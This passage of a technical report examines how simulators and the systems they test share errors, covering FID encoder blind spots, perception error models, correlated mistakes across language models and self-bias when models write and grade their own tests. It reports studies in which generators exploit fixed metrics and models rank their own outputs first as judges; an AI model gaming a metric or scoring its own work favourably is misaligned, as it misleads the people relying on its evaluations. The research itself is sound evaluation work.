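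Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, followed a JiT model during such training. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its distance measured with Inception fell by 29.4%, while its distance measured with CLIP rose by 8.5%. They also searched for a single noise pattern that would lower a finished generator's FID when added to every picture, without changing the generator's weights. The pattern they found lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but covered the pictures in visible speckle. This is the most direct demonstration in the group of a blind spot, because only the noise changed.

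Their remedy is to add an encoder that keeps changing during training, so that the generator cannot exploit a fixed set of blind spots. The best version started from Inception, the encoder that was easy to fool. Freezing the added copy of Inception made all the scores worse, so the problem was more that the encoder was fixed than that it was Inception.

Using several encoders in training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for generators trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, with three other encoders held out. For the largest generator in the family that Yang and colleagues used for the table, the paper's averages imply that before this training the score was 7.65 on the training encoders and 6.09 on the held-out ones. After it, the scores were 1.09 and 2.69. A newer method,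 which describes the features as several clusters instead of one, brought them to 1.02 and 1.88. With that method, the training encoders could barely separate the generated pictures from real photographs, but the held-out encoders still could.

### Which encoder counts as independent

An encoder that was not used in training may still be closely related to one that was. In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained some generators to match networks that imitated Inception or DINOv3, and others to match versions of MAE. They checked the results with DINOv2 and CLIP, neither of which was used in training. But DINOv2 belongs to the same family as DINOv3, so they write that "CLIP is the strictly independent check".

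The generator matched to the Inception imitation had a CLIP distance of 78.19, the worst of the five generators that used a pretrained encoder. One of the MAE generators had a worse FID (6.66 against 4.88) but a CLIP distance of only 25.87 and visibly better pictures. These are plain distances, so they are not comparable with the ratios in the table. A blind spot in Inception may not be the only cause, since Van Assel and colleagues also found that Inception's features gave a noisier training signal.

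The relationship between DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not affect the ranking here, since the DINOv3 generator ranked first under both DINOv2 and CLIP. The table in Yang and colleagues gives more reason to worry about related encoders. Among the copies trained on a single encoder, the one matched to SigLIP had the best CLIP score, and SigLIP and CLIP were both trained on images paired with text. SigLIP may be a better encoder, but its similarity to CLIP could explain part of the result.

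The encoder used to check a simulator has to be independent of both the generator and the system under test. CLIP was independent in these experiments, but it would be a poor check on images meant for a detector with a CLIP backbone. The experiments also used everyday photographs, and most of the generators were trained directly on the quantity being scored. If a defence simulator's developers used an encoder only for a perceptual loss, training would push the simulator less strongly toward images that exploit the encoder's blind spots, so the gap would probably differ in size.

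### Policies made from video generators

A robot's policy and a world model can also be the same network. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), notes that developers can use a world model as a simulator, train a policy on its predictions or couple it directly to the choice of actions, and that they can combine these uses.

*Cosmos Policy* combines several of them. It fine-tunes Cosmos-Predict2, which turns an image and a text description into a short video, on recordings of people operating a robot, without changing the network's structure. The developers add the robot's joint positions, its actions and a value (a prediction of how well the task will turn out) to the sequence as if they were extra video frames. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence starts with the current joint positions and images, followed by the next actions, the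 joint positions and images expected afterwards, and the value.

The network learns to choose actions from half of each training batch, to predict what an action will lead to from a quarter, and to predict the value of the result from the other quarter. To plan, it proposes several actions, predicts the outcome of each, and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. Planning raised the task completion rate by 12.5 percent on two difficult tasks with a real robot.

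If the network has no good representation of a bag slipping out of the gripper, that single flaw may lead it to propose a weak grip, predict that the bag will hold, and rate the result highly. *Cosmos Policy* describes a related weakness in the training data, which is that a world model trained only on successful demonstrations may predict poorly outside the narrow range of situations they cover. The developers therefore recorded the policy's own attempts, including failures, and fine-tuned a copy of the policy on them to improve its predictions, while the original continued to choose the actions.

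The developers used these predictions for planning but tested on standard simulation benchmarks and real robots, so the network was not used to evaluate itself. But developers also build simulators from the same family of networks. *World-VLA-Loop* starts its simulator from a Cosmos-Predict2 checkpoint, trains it on simulated robot data, and then fine-tunes it on a few successes and near-successes in each new setting. If someone tested Cosmos Policy in that simulator, the policy and the simulator would both derive from the same pretrained network. *World-VLA-Loop* uses a vision-language-action policy, which developers usually build from models of still images and text, so its results do not measure the effect of that overlap.

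The newer *Cosmos 3* (2026) includes a policy that predicts video and actions together. To check the video, its developers ran each predicted series of actions in a separate simulator and compared the frames pixel by pixel. For the robot's wrist camera, the agreement was 17.33 decibels, or a typical error of about 14% of the full brightness range. *Cosmos 3* calls the agreement strong. Comparing with a separate simulator is the right kind of check, but an average over all pixels would hardly change if a thin cable were missing from the video.

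### Whether fine-tuning separates the models

One objection is that nobody uses a pretrained network unchanged. The detector's developers fine-tune it to find vehicles and the simulator's developers fine-tune it to draw them, and after enough training the two versions may have little in common. Stein and colleagues improved their generator with 14 pairs of multi-spectral images, which shows how much a few well-chosen examples can do.

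Fine-tuning cannot help if the encoder stays frozen and the system has no other source for the missing information. Even if the encoder's weights can change, fine-tuning must include examples that correct them. If neither team has photographs of well-hidden tanks, both can fine-tune for weeks without reducing the shared weakness.

Li and colleagues partly tested whether an encoder's influence persists when training continues without it. They first added an alignment loss to images generated from pure noise, which have no real counterpart to align with. The generator then drifted towards typical examples, such as dogs that tended to appear close up and centred on simple backgrounds. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images a generator covers, fell from 0.452 to 0.252 even with the weakest alignment loss. Another 2,500 training updates without that loss raised recall only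 to 0.290, reversing about a fifth of the drop.

A useful influence also lasted when Li and colleagues aligned the generator with DINOv2 earlier, while it was learning to reconstruct real images. Its pictures were still better after a second stage of training without DINOv2, which changed the weights by only 2–4%. These runs were fairly short and used the same general photo collection, so longer fine-tuning on new material might erase more. Still, they are evidence against assuming that fine-tuning removes what models inherit from a shared pretrained network.

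The encoder comparisons leave the larger question open. Yang, Gao, Van Assel, Zhang and their colleagues all varied the encoder used to train the generator, but none of them put a detector on the other side. A direct experiment would take two encoders, $A$ and $B$, and build a detector and a scene generator on each. Paired trials would then give the rate of hidden failures for all four combinations. With $H_{AB}$ as the rate for a detector built on $A$ and a generator built on $B$, the effect of sharing is

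$$\tfrac{1}{2}(H_{AA} + H_{BB}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(H_{AB} + H_{BA})$$

Each detector and each generator appears once in the matched pairs and once in the mixed pairs, so a generally poor encoder does not by itself produce a difference between them. In the earlier example with invented rates, where bad encoders both weaken the detector and make the generator's pictures too easy, the matched pairs would hide failures in 32% of hard situations and the mixed pairs in 20%. Running the experiment with frozen encoders and again after fine-tuning would show how much of this 12-point difference fine-tuning removes.

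## Shared data, labels and learning methods

A simulator and the system it tests can share errors even when their encoders are unrelated, because both can learn from the same photographs and miss whatever those photographs lack. The earlier formula for a shared encoder also applies to a shared dataset, with dataset $D$ in place of encoder $B$. Using the same dataset, instead of two chosen separately, changes the chance that both errors occur in situation $x$ by $\mathrm{Cov}_D(m_D(x), g_D(x))$. This covariance is positive if datasets that leave the detector weak in $x$ also tend to make the simulator too easy there.

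### Gaps in common data

Generated pictures can resemble their training pictures closely enough for a classifier to identify which collection the generator was trained on. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a network on a million pictures from each of three large collections to tell which collection a new picture belonged to. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then trained a separate diffusion model on each collection and repeated the experiment with the generated pictures. Accuracy was 77.6%, so the generators had reproduced most of the differences that a classifier can use to tell the collections apart.

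Some of those differences would not matter to a detector. Pictures in one collection, YFCC, are darker than the others, and classifying pictures by their average colour alone identified the right collection 48.5% of the time. But real pictures reduced to the outlines of their objects still gave 73.2% accuracy, so the collections also differ in what they show. YFCC tends towards outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp contains many digital graphics. Zeng and colleagues showed that a generator inherits its dataset's biases, but they did not test a detector, so it remains unknown from their experiment whether one trained on the same pictures fails where the generator is wrong.

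A spacecraft approaching a satellite has to work out the satellite's orientation from camera images. Almost no labelled photographs exist of any given satellite in orbit, so developers train on rendered images. The SPEED+ benchmark has about 60,000 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and about 9,500 real photographs of a mock-up, lit either by soft light like that reflected from the Earth (the "lightbox" set) or by a lamp that imitates direct sunlight ("sunlamp"). The renderer uses a quick formula for how foil and metal reflect light, and it does not reproduce the bright highlights, hard shadows and overexposed patches that are common in the real photographs.

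Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a network on 28,000 of the rendered images and measured the error in its estimates of the satellite's rotation. The average error was 1.05 radians (60 degrees) on other rendered images, 1.75 on the lightbox photographs and 2.05 on the sunlamp photographs. Random guesses would be off by about 2.2 radians. The network was therefore barely better than guessing in the sunlamp's harsh light, which testing on rendered images did not reveal.

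These figures come from a single run of one of the weaker versions in the study. In that version a ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on everyday photographs, stayed frozen, and only a small network after it learned from the rendered images. Dolgov also tried a smaller training set, and a version in which the last stage of the ResNet-50 learned too. Averaged over three runs, the errors in radians were:

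| Version | Rendered | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 4,000 training images | 1.65 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| Frozen, 28,000 training images | 1.03 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Last stage trained, 28,000 images | 0.32 | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Random guessing | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.21 |

The change from the first version to the second, which also gave the small network more detailed features, cut the error by 0.62 radians on rendered images but by only 0.05 on sunlamp photographs. Training the last stage cut it by 0.71 and 0.45 radians, respectively. A developer who saw only the scores on rendered images would have thought the two changes about equally useful.

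A margin of error calibrated on rendered images similarly failed on photographs. For the versions with a trained last stage, a margin of about half a radian covered 90% of the errors on rendered images, but only 21–38% of the errors on lightbox photographs and 9–15% of those on sunlamp photographs. A navigation system that relied on this margin would treat most of the wrong estimates as sound.

Dolgov tried to fill the gap by varying the brightness of the training images and adding blur, noise and soft glare. With the last stage trained, this lowered the lightbox error from 1.17 to 0.99 radians, but the sunlamp error changed by no more than it did between repeat runs. The added glare was smooth, unlike a hard highlight on foil. Such variation helps to the extent that developers correctly guess what is missing, and a team that builds both the simulator and the training set will probably make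 the same guess for both.

The SPEED+ renderer is hand-written rather than learned, and Dolgov deliberately used a simple network. A stronger published method closes far more of the gap. There are also no paired trials, so the results show average errors, not how often the simulator misses failures. But a defence programme short of real photographs could easily end up with the same arrangement, with one source supplying both the training images and the test.

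### Objects that the labelling tool misses

Sometimes the photographs exist but their labels are wrong. Labelling a large collection by hand is slow, so a team may use an automatic tool that draws a box around each object or writes a caption for each picture. Suppose the collection includes 100 trucks under nets, and the tool finds only the 10 that are easiest to see. The detector learns to find those 10 and ignore the other 90, because training penalises it for reporting a truck where the labels show none.

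The generator learns from the same labels. Its examples of "a truck under a net" are the 10 badly hidden trucks, while the other 90 pictures have captions such as "the edge of a wood". When a tester asks for a truck under a net, the generator draws a badly hidden one, and the detector finds it. The two models share no weights, and a larger collection would not help if the same tool labelled it. (The generator might also put a well-hidden truck in a scene labelled as empty, in which case the test would count the detector's miss as a correct answer.)

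An experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows how captions limit a generator. They used one model to write a short caption for each picture in their three collections, and a single image generator to turn the captions back into pictures. For the generated pictures, a classifier identified the source collection 58.1% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the original pictures, so about half of the advantage over guessing remained. Since the same generator drew all the pictures, the remaining differences between collections must have come from the captions. The generator could not restore an object that a caption left out, except by chance.

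Tools vary widely in how often they miss objects. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked three general-purpose models to list the objects in 30 aerial images averaging 71 objects each. GPT-6.1 listed 88% of the true objects, Claude Sonnet 5.5 68% and Gemini 3.8 26%. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings on images deliberately chosen to be crowded, and malformed lists explain part of Gemini's low figure. A specialised labelling tool with people checking its output should do better, though people would also have trouble spotting well-hidden trucks.

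### Simulator parts that imitate the detector

Some simulators do not generate images. To test a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, developers need only the list of objects that the detector would report. A perception error model produces this list from the objects' true positions, including mistakes like those the detector makes. The simulator therefore depends on the detector by design.

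Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, built such models for detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The input is a short description of each vehicle or pedestrian, including its position, its size and how much of it is hidden. The output is the probability that the detector finds the object and the likely error in the position it reports. The simulator then draws a result at random from these probabilities.

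In a full test, the simulator computes a laser scan $h(s)$ from the complete state of the simulated world $s$, the detector $f$ processes the scan, and the planner $g$ reacts. The imitation $\tilde{f}$ works from the short description $\tilde{s}$, and the aim is that

$$g(\tilde{f}(\tilde{s})) \approx g(f(h(s)))$$

In one experiment this cut the computing time for each frame by a factor of about 20.

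The model treats each real object separately, so it can overlook a car but cannot report one that isn't there. Sadeghi and colleagues measured the consequences in the driving simulator CARLA. They ran the same planner with the actual detector, with the imitation and with the true positions of all objects:

| | Actual detector | Imitation | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
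| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 81.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |

The imitation reproduced the number of collisions well. But on some routes the actual detector mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which kept the planner from finishing. This never happened with the imitation, so a test that relied on it would have missed those failures.

Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, removed this restriction. The input to their model is the list of true objects $S$, with the position, heading, size, motion and type of each, and a map of the road $M$. The model looks at the whole scene at once, and it has 128 spare slots that can become false detections. For each object and each slot it draws a random code, and a decoder turns the codes $Z$ into a list of detections $\tilde{B}$:

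$$Z \sim p(Z \mid S, M), \qquad \tilde{B} = f(Z, S, M)$$

Each new draw of $Z$ gives another plausible set of mistakes for the same scene. Hanselmann and colleagues ran a detector on recorded drives that they had left out of the detector's training, then trained the model to reproduce the detector's output, including false detections.

They did this for three camera-based detectors. The planner chose a path that led to a collision within three seconds in 3.2–3.4% of scenes with the actual detectors and 3.4–3.6% with the imitations. These rates are close, although the collisions may occur in different scenes. Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for the worst plausible mistakes by adjusting $Z$, within three standard deviations of its mean, to bring the planned path closer to another object. The collision rate rose to 5.9–6.3%, an increase of up to 85%. Such a search can expose planner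 weaknesses that random draws would seldom reveal.

However, a perception error model can only find mistakes that its input allows for. A bare truck and one under camouflage netting in the same place have the same $S$ and $M$, so the model gives them the same chance of detection. Developers could add camouflage to the description, but to fit the model they would then need recordings of the detector's output on camouflaged trucks, which they lack. The model also reveals nothing new about the detector, which does not run during the test. Because the mistakes depend on the detector's weights, developers have to refit the model whenever they retrain the detector.

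### Errors common to separate developers

Two teams with separate photographs and labels may still choose similar networks and train them in similar ways, which would give the networks similar inductive biases. Comparing models from different companies cannot isolate this effect, because the companies' training data also overlap, but it does give an idea of how much dependence remains between the models.

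The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. It covers 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If models picked among the wrong answers at random, the figures would be 13% and 33%.

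Being from the same company explained little of this agreement. After allowing for the models' accuracy, it raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. On the second leaderboard, being from the same company added only 2 points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even across companies and architectures. However, the random baseline is too low because a question may have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others. Some of the excess agreement therefore comes from the difficulty of the questions and would also appear between people.

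The same paper used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake, which is closely analogous to a hidden failure. Models less accurate than the marker got inflated scores, particularly if they came from the same company as the marker.

Forecasts show a similar pattern, though the correlations are easy to misread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models. Some models might have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions on which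 all three had been both nearly certain and right. The average correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. But both errors contain the same outcome, and this alone produces a high correlation. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random, independently of each other and of the outcome, with a standard deviation $s$. The correlation between their errors is

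$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o) + s^2}$$

where $o$ is the outcome. If half the questions resolve as yes, $\mathrm{Var}(o)$ is 0.25, and with $s = 0.25$ the correlation is 0.80. Two forecasters with nothing in common would thus match Spiro's figures. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from research published in 2014, before any of the questions existed. A fair comparison would apply the same calculation to people's forecasts on the same questions.

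In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself makes their errors correlate. After a linear trend was removed, the correlation between models was still 0.60–0.69. The earlier finding that errors were not clearly more correlated within model families is based on average correlations before the trend was removed, which were 0.833 for pairs from the same family and 0.825 for pairs from different families. Pairs from the same generation were more correlated than other pairs (0.871 against 0.824), but this was one of many exploratory tests, which were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

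### Asking a different model

A tester needs to know how much less often two models make the same error when they come from different developers. Shi and colleagues measured this with 260 screenshots, in which a model had to find the point to click to carry out an instruction. When GPT-6.1 chose a wrong point, a second request to GPT-6.1 gave practically the same wrong point 83% of the time, while a request to Gemini 3.8 gave it 39% of the time. Sonnet 5.5's errors were repeated 64% of the time by Sonnet and 29% of the time by Gemini, and Gemini's errors were repeated 73% of the time by Gemini and 48% of the time by Sonnet.

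Using a different model removed about half of the repeated errors, or somewhat less. The remaining agreement is still high, given that a screen has many wrong points and two unrelated errors would seldom land on the same one. The screens probably often contained one tempting wrong button. Disagreement between models also helped reveal errors. A second request to GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while a request to Gemini exposed 14 but flagged 14% of all items instead of 4%.

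The benefit was much smaller for objects that a model consistently overlooked, which is the case closest to a camouflaged vehicle. Shi and colleagues tested the other two models on objects that GPT-6.1 had missed in three separate attempts. In a single attempt, each model found only 0.7% to 9% of these objects in aerial images and two other photograph collections, and 18% to 26% on document pages. GPT-6.1 was the best of the three at finding objects, so the low figures are partly due to the other models being weaker, and not only to all three missing the same things. A simulator's developer could face the same problem if the best available generator handles camouflage worse than the detector does.

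The estimation experiment leads to a similar conclusion. Errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. $N$ correlated answers are as informative as $N/(1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Thirty answers from one model are therefore as informative as about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from thirty different models would be as informative as about 1.7. Mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one of them, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

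A simulator trained independently should remove errors peculiar to one network or one training run. It can still share errors caused by images missing from both developers' data or by objects that are hidden from view. Testers deciding whether to buy a second simulator should therefore compare what the training sets contain as well as who trained the models.

Most of these results concern language models, whose developers use much of the same public text. Contractors with their own classified recordings might have less data in common, although rare situations would probably be scarce in all of their collections. The models in these comparisons also attempted the same task, whereas a generator draws a vehicle and a detector finds it. The correlations are good evidence that using separate developers does not guarantee independent errors, but they cannot replace measuring the particular simulator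 and detector.

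## Models tested on material they generated

Some developers ask a language model to write a test and then give the test to the same model. They use models to write tests because new models quickly reach top scores on existing ones, and writing good questions by hand is slow and expensive. A model's results on its own test are the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much a simulator inflates the score of a closely related system.

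### Measuring self-bias

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests of mathematics and language understanding, each with an answer key. All seven then took every test, along with an established human-made test of each subject.

Raw scores on two tests are hard to compare, since one test may simply be easier. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of $K$ reference models on the same test. If $a(M,T)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ on test $T$, its relative performance is

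$$R(M,T) = \frac{a(M,T)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a(M_k,T)}$$

The model's self-bias is its relative performance on the test it wrote, $T_M$, minus its relative performance on the human-made one, $T_H$:

$$B(M) = R(M,T_M) - R(M,T_H)$$

Suppose a model scores 60% on the human-made test, where the reference models also average 60%. On the test it generated, it scores 77% and they average 70%. Its relative performance goes from 1.0 to 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1.

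The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The seven models were also the reference models here, so their relative scores on the human-made test average 1. Models therefore scored, on average, about 10% above the group mean on their own mathematics tests and 6% above it on their own language understanding tests.

Some self-bias scores were negative. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, generally did worse relative to the other models on the generated tests than on the human-made ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to data contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions. A statistical check found significant contamination in two of the seven models for mathematics and four for language understanding. Contamination raises a model's score on the human-made test, which lowers its apparent self-bias. It also lowers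 the other models' relative scores on that test, so their self-bias looks too large. These effects cancel in the average over all seven models but can badly distort the figure for any one model. A simulator check has the same weakness if the detector was trained on the real photographs used for comparison.

### Why wrong answer keys matter most

To find the source of the bias, Yuan and colleagues had the model supply only one part of the test at a time. They first paired human-written questions with the model's answer key. They then used the model's questions, but had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reword and answer them. Finally, they had the model reword human-written questions and kept the human answers.

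| Part taken from the model | Mathematics | Language understanding | Counterpart in a simulated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 | Labels |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 | Choice of scenes |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 | Image style |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 | |
| Whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 | |

The answer key accounts for 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is greater than the bias of the whole test, presumably because the parts overlap, so these percentages are only a rough guide to each part's importance.

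A wrong answer key raises a model's score only if the model repeats the mistake when it takes the test, and models tend to do so. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a certain question. If the model writes the key and later answers the question independently, the two answers match with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. Yuan and colleagues compare the average of this over $T$ models with the average when a randomly chosen model writes the key. The difference is

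$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y \big(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\big)^2 \ge 0$$

This is the variance of $p_i(y)$ between models, summed over the possible answers. It has the same form as the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which comes from differences between inputs.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 14, but a model answers 12 nine times out of ten and 14 otherwise. If the same model writes the answer key in a separate run, it will be marked right 82% of the time, although its true accuracy is 10%. If the key came from another model that answers 14 nine times out of ten and 12 otherwise, the first model would score 18%.

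Tests of computer programs come closer to measuring hidden failures. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write programs, kept the faulty ones, and had the models write tests to expose the faults. Tests written before the code caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught 14%, so the hiding rate, as defined earlier, rose from 75% to 86%. Both rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to expose.

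Since the same model wrote the tests in both cases, the difference comes from whether it could see the faulty code. A simulator's developers could introduce a similar dependence if they adjusted the scenes while watching the detector's results. If the detector missed a vehicle, they might assume the rendering was wrong and redraw the vehicle until the detector found it.

### Models that also judge the answers

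A translation has no single right answer, so someone has to judge its quality. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, gave this job to the model that had written the test. Three models each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), and all three translated every text into English. The model that wrote a text then scored the translations, and the researchers converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best:

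| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Every model ranked first on its own test, so a customer relying on any one test would have chosen the model that wrote it. Xu and colleagues define the bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model places higher on its own test. Claude's bias is −0.55 (1.12 minus 1.67). The true order of the three models is unknown, so the figure measures disagreement with the other models rather than error.

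When the models wrote the test texts and a separate translation metric judged the translations, the biases were −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. They grew to −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55 when the models also judged the translations. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, but they do not simply add up. When the models only judged translations of human-written texts, the biases were −0.30, −0.44 and −0.30, which for Gemini and GPT are larger than when they also wrote the texts. This comparison is loose because the texts differed.

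The bias was largest in languages the models handled poorly. When they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, it stayed within about 0.15 of zero. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts became repetitive. One repeats an Aymara word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it as a sensible English sentence about mobile phones. In general, Gemini repaired its own broken texts somewhat more often than the other two models did. As measured by the separate metric, the bias was smaller for the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts than for the 50 least varied (−0.17 versus −0.24 for Gemini, and −0.20 versus −0.30 for GPT).

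Camouflaged vehicles probably resemble Bemba in this respect. A generator with few examples to learn from is likely to produce a narrow range of pictures, and a related detector may perform better on them than on real pictures.

### From questions to scenes

The answer key for a simulated scene lists the type and position of each object. A simulator that places a 3D model of a tank in a wood has the tank's exact position, so a miss is counted even if every detector makes it. Tests on simulated scenes should therefore avoid the largest part of the self-bias found in language tests.

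However, this fails when a generator draws the picture from a requested layout, because the simulator then records only where the tank was supposed to be. *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generated aerial pictures this way to train detectors. The generator sometimes left out objects, added extra ones or put them in the wrong place, particularly when they were small. To correct the labels, Li and colleagues ran a pretrained detector on each picture. They deleted a label if the detector found nothing there, added one for a confident extra detection, and moved a box if the detector confidently placed it elsewhere.

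Deleting these labels slightly improved the detectors trained on the pictures, but in a test it could hide important failures. The procedure cannot distinguish a vehicle that the generator failed to draw from one that it drew but made hard to see. It deletes the label in both cases, so if the system under test missed a vehicle that was in the picture, the miss would count as correct.

Stein and colleagues also used a detector, Grounding DINO, to draw boxes around camouflaged vehicles in generated pictures. They then trained a version of Grounding DINO on those pictures. They avoided most of the risk of shared errors by taking the vehicle types from the original photographs, correcting false and missing boxes by eye, and testing on real photographs. A team that generated thousands of test scenes might be tempted to skip the manual check.

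Faulty labels can also penalise a good detector. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when one model's answers were used as the answer key, more accurate models lost points for correct answers to questions the first model had got wrong. Similarly, a simulated test counts a detection as a false alarm when the detector correctly finds a well-hidden vehicle that the labelling tool missed.

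The choice of scenes matters because a generator may produce more of what it does well. When Xu and colleagues asked each model to write a translation along with its text, the translation metric's error score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7, apparently because Gemini wrote texts that were easier to translate. A scene generator could similarly put the tank in the open because it draws open ground better than undergrowth.

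Yuan and colleagues' formula would largely miss this problem. If the tank is equally easy for every detector to find, the scores of the reference detectors and the system under test rise together, and their ratio barely changes. The generator in the camouflage example could therefore hide most of the real failures and still have a self-bias near zero, because self-bias measures how much a test favours one system over others, not how closely the test matches reality.

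The best evidence on image style comes from image generators used as classifiers. To classify a picture, researchers add noise to it, have a diffusion model predict that noise under each of several captions, and choose the caption that gives the smallest error. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion this way. The versions classified each other's pictures less accurately than their own. For the newest, SD3-m, accuracy on pictures of two objects fell by as much as 38 percentage points.

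Three people had checked every picture against its caption, so wrong labels cannot explain the drop. Jeong and colleagues suggest that style is the cause, since SD3-m tends to produce glossy pictures with the objects in the centre. But the checked pictures include only scenes that each version could draw, so the choice of scenes may also have contributed. Some comparisons also rely on very few pictures, as the oldest version produced only six usable ones for the questions about relative position.

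In these experiments, the same network generated and classified the pictures. A scene generator and a detector are usually separate networks, even if they share an encoder, so the effect of style is likely to be smaller for them.

### Combining several generators

Yuan and colleagues address the problem by having several models build the test together. The models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers and reasoning. The method then combines the resulting tests and gives each a weight based on how well its scores correlate with those of the combined test. It recalculates the weights until they settle.

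In mathematics, the changes to individual questions lowered the average self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting then lowered it to 0.014. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling, which dilutes the bias because each model mainly answers questions written by others. Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, the average correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

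A high correlation means that the generated test separates strong models from weak ones much as the human-made test does. The correlation would be the same if every score on the generated test were 20 points too high. A high correlation is therefore useful for choosing between two detectors, but it cannot show that either one finds the required share of vehicles.

Pooling does not remove errors common to all the generators. Although the method removed almost nine tenths of the self-bias in mathematics, the share of wrong answers in the keys fell only from 12.3% to 10.8%, as judged by o3-mini. Neither figure would include mistakes that o3-mini shares with the generators.

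Voting on the answers has the same limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which is better than the average model (about 75%) and worse than the best (90.5%). A few questions were flawed or relied on a document the models did not have, which accounts for some of the shared errors.

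Choosing dissimilar generators should somewhat reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how many patterns of wording 38 models share by measuring how well a compression program could shorten their answers together. It then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The fifth of pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and the fifth with the least similar averaged 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect (0.141 against 0.139). The chance level accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for some questions being harder than others, so difficulty may explain part of the remaining agreement.

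Weighting scene generators by agreement also risks giving the most realistic scenes the least weight. This could happen if only one of five generators could draw a well-hidden tank and its scenes ranked the detectors differently from the other four. Crossed tests, which run several detectors on scenes from each of several generators, can expose a generator that favours a related detector, but they cannot reveal an error that all the generators make. For example, pooling pictures from the two image-editing models that Stein and colleagues tried would still yield few realistic examples of multi-spectral camouflage.

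## Correct outputs reached for the wrong reasons

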